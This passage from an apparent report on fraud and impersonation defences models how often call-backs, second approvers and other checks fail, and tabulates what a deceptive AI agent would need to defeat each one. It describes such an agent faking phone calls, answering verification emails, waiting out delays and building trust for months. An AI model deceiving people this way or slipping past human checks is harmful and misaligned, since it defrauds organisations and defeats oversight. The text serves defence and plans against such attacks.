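The second check adds much protection only if the supervisor looks for separate evidence, for example by asking the technicians' employer whether the visit has ended. A supervisor who reads only the email and the duty manager's "confirmed by phone" note might miss 90% of the orders that reach them. The two checks together would then miss 9%, hardly better than the 10% missed by the call alone.

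If the agent controls both the director's mailbox and the company's phone system, it can defeat both checks. The duty manager dials the right number but reaches a synthetic voice. The supervisor then emails the director to make sure, and the agent replies. The failed checks leave the guards more confident than they were before.

If k is the probability that one deceiver controls both routes, and a and b are the shares that the two checks miss otherwise, the share that gets through is:

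k + (1 − k) × a × b

With k at 20%, this comes to 24%, nearly five times the original 5%. A third check through the same company systems would reduce it only to 22%, if that check also misses half of the forgeries when the agent doesn't control the systems. A check that misses half but doesn't depend on those systems would reduce it to 12%. The company should therefore use its next few minutes to check with a different source, such as the technicians' employer, instead of sending the director another message.

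### What a patient agent would have to do

The table uses the best evidence for each practice. "Not evaluated" means there seems to be no published measurement of the practice's effect on pretexts.

| Practice | Best evidence | Time it takes | What an agent would need to defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-back | Single cases; not evaluated | Minutes | Control of the phone line, or an already deceived person at the other end |
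| Second approver | A small experiment on nurses; not evaluated | Minutes to a day | Evidence that fools both people |
| Code word | Single cases; not evaluated | Seconds | A written or overheard copy of the word |
| Signed request or police portal | Not evaluated | Seconds, after registration | A hijacked account or key |
| Phone number authentication | Fraudsters changed numbers; effect on losses unknown | None for the recipient | Any genuine number |
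| Name matching | 10–17% less money lost at first, then no discernible effect | About a second | An account in the right name, or a victim who ignores the warning |
| Payment delay | Effect not isolated | Hours to days | A story that nobody checks during the delay |
| Recall | 58% of the money frozen in cases the FBI team handled | Used after payment | A quick onward transfer |
| Questions, calls and cameras in an emergency | Single cases; not evaluated | Seconds to minutes | Good research, and nobody on site to contradict it |
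| Registry of swatting targets | Not evaluated | Seconds | An unregistered target |
| Shared alerts | One evacuation avoided | Seconds, if the alert exists | A new story |
| Phishing training | 2% lower failure rate | Seconds to minutes per lesson | A better email |

Checks for signs of lying are likely to weaken first. Fluent synthetic speech removes the odd accents and hesitations that a dispatcher might notice, and an agent can rewrite its story each time to avoid matching any alert. Lists of phone numbers and bank accounts linked to fraud will also be less useful against a deceiver with many identities, although the Oregon case shows that such a list can work when a thief reuses an account.

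French experience suggests that even a successful check may push fraudsters to other methods. In *Strengthening the security of European payments*, Beau (2026) says that stronger authentication halved fraud on online card payments between 2018 and 2025, but fraudsters turned to manipulating customers into approving payments themselves. In 2025, French fraud losses fell by €46 million on cards and €43 million on cheques, but rose by €130 million on transfers. Some of that rise would have happened anyway, since instant transfers more than doubled in value. Beau also warns that AI could let criminals manipulate people on an industrial scale.

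A patient agent can pass some checks that would stop a hurried fraudster. It can wait for a code word to appear in an email, wait out a payment delay, or send harmless requests for months until its messages seem routine. Call-backs and direct observation should hold up better, provided they use systems the agent can't access, because waiting doesn't give it control of a phone line or change what a camera in the server room shows.

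A company could prepare by listing what each of its agents can read, write and redirect. If an agent manages the phone directory, the guards should keep the director's number on paper. If it can also edit the camera feed, a guard should check the server room in person.
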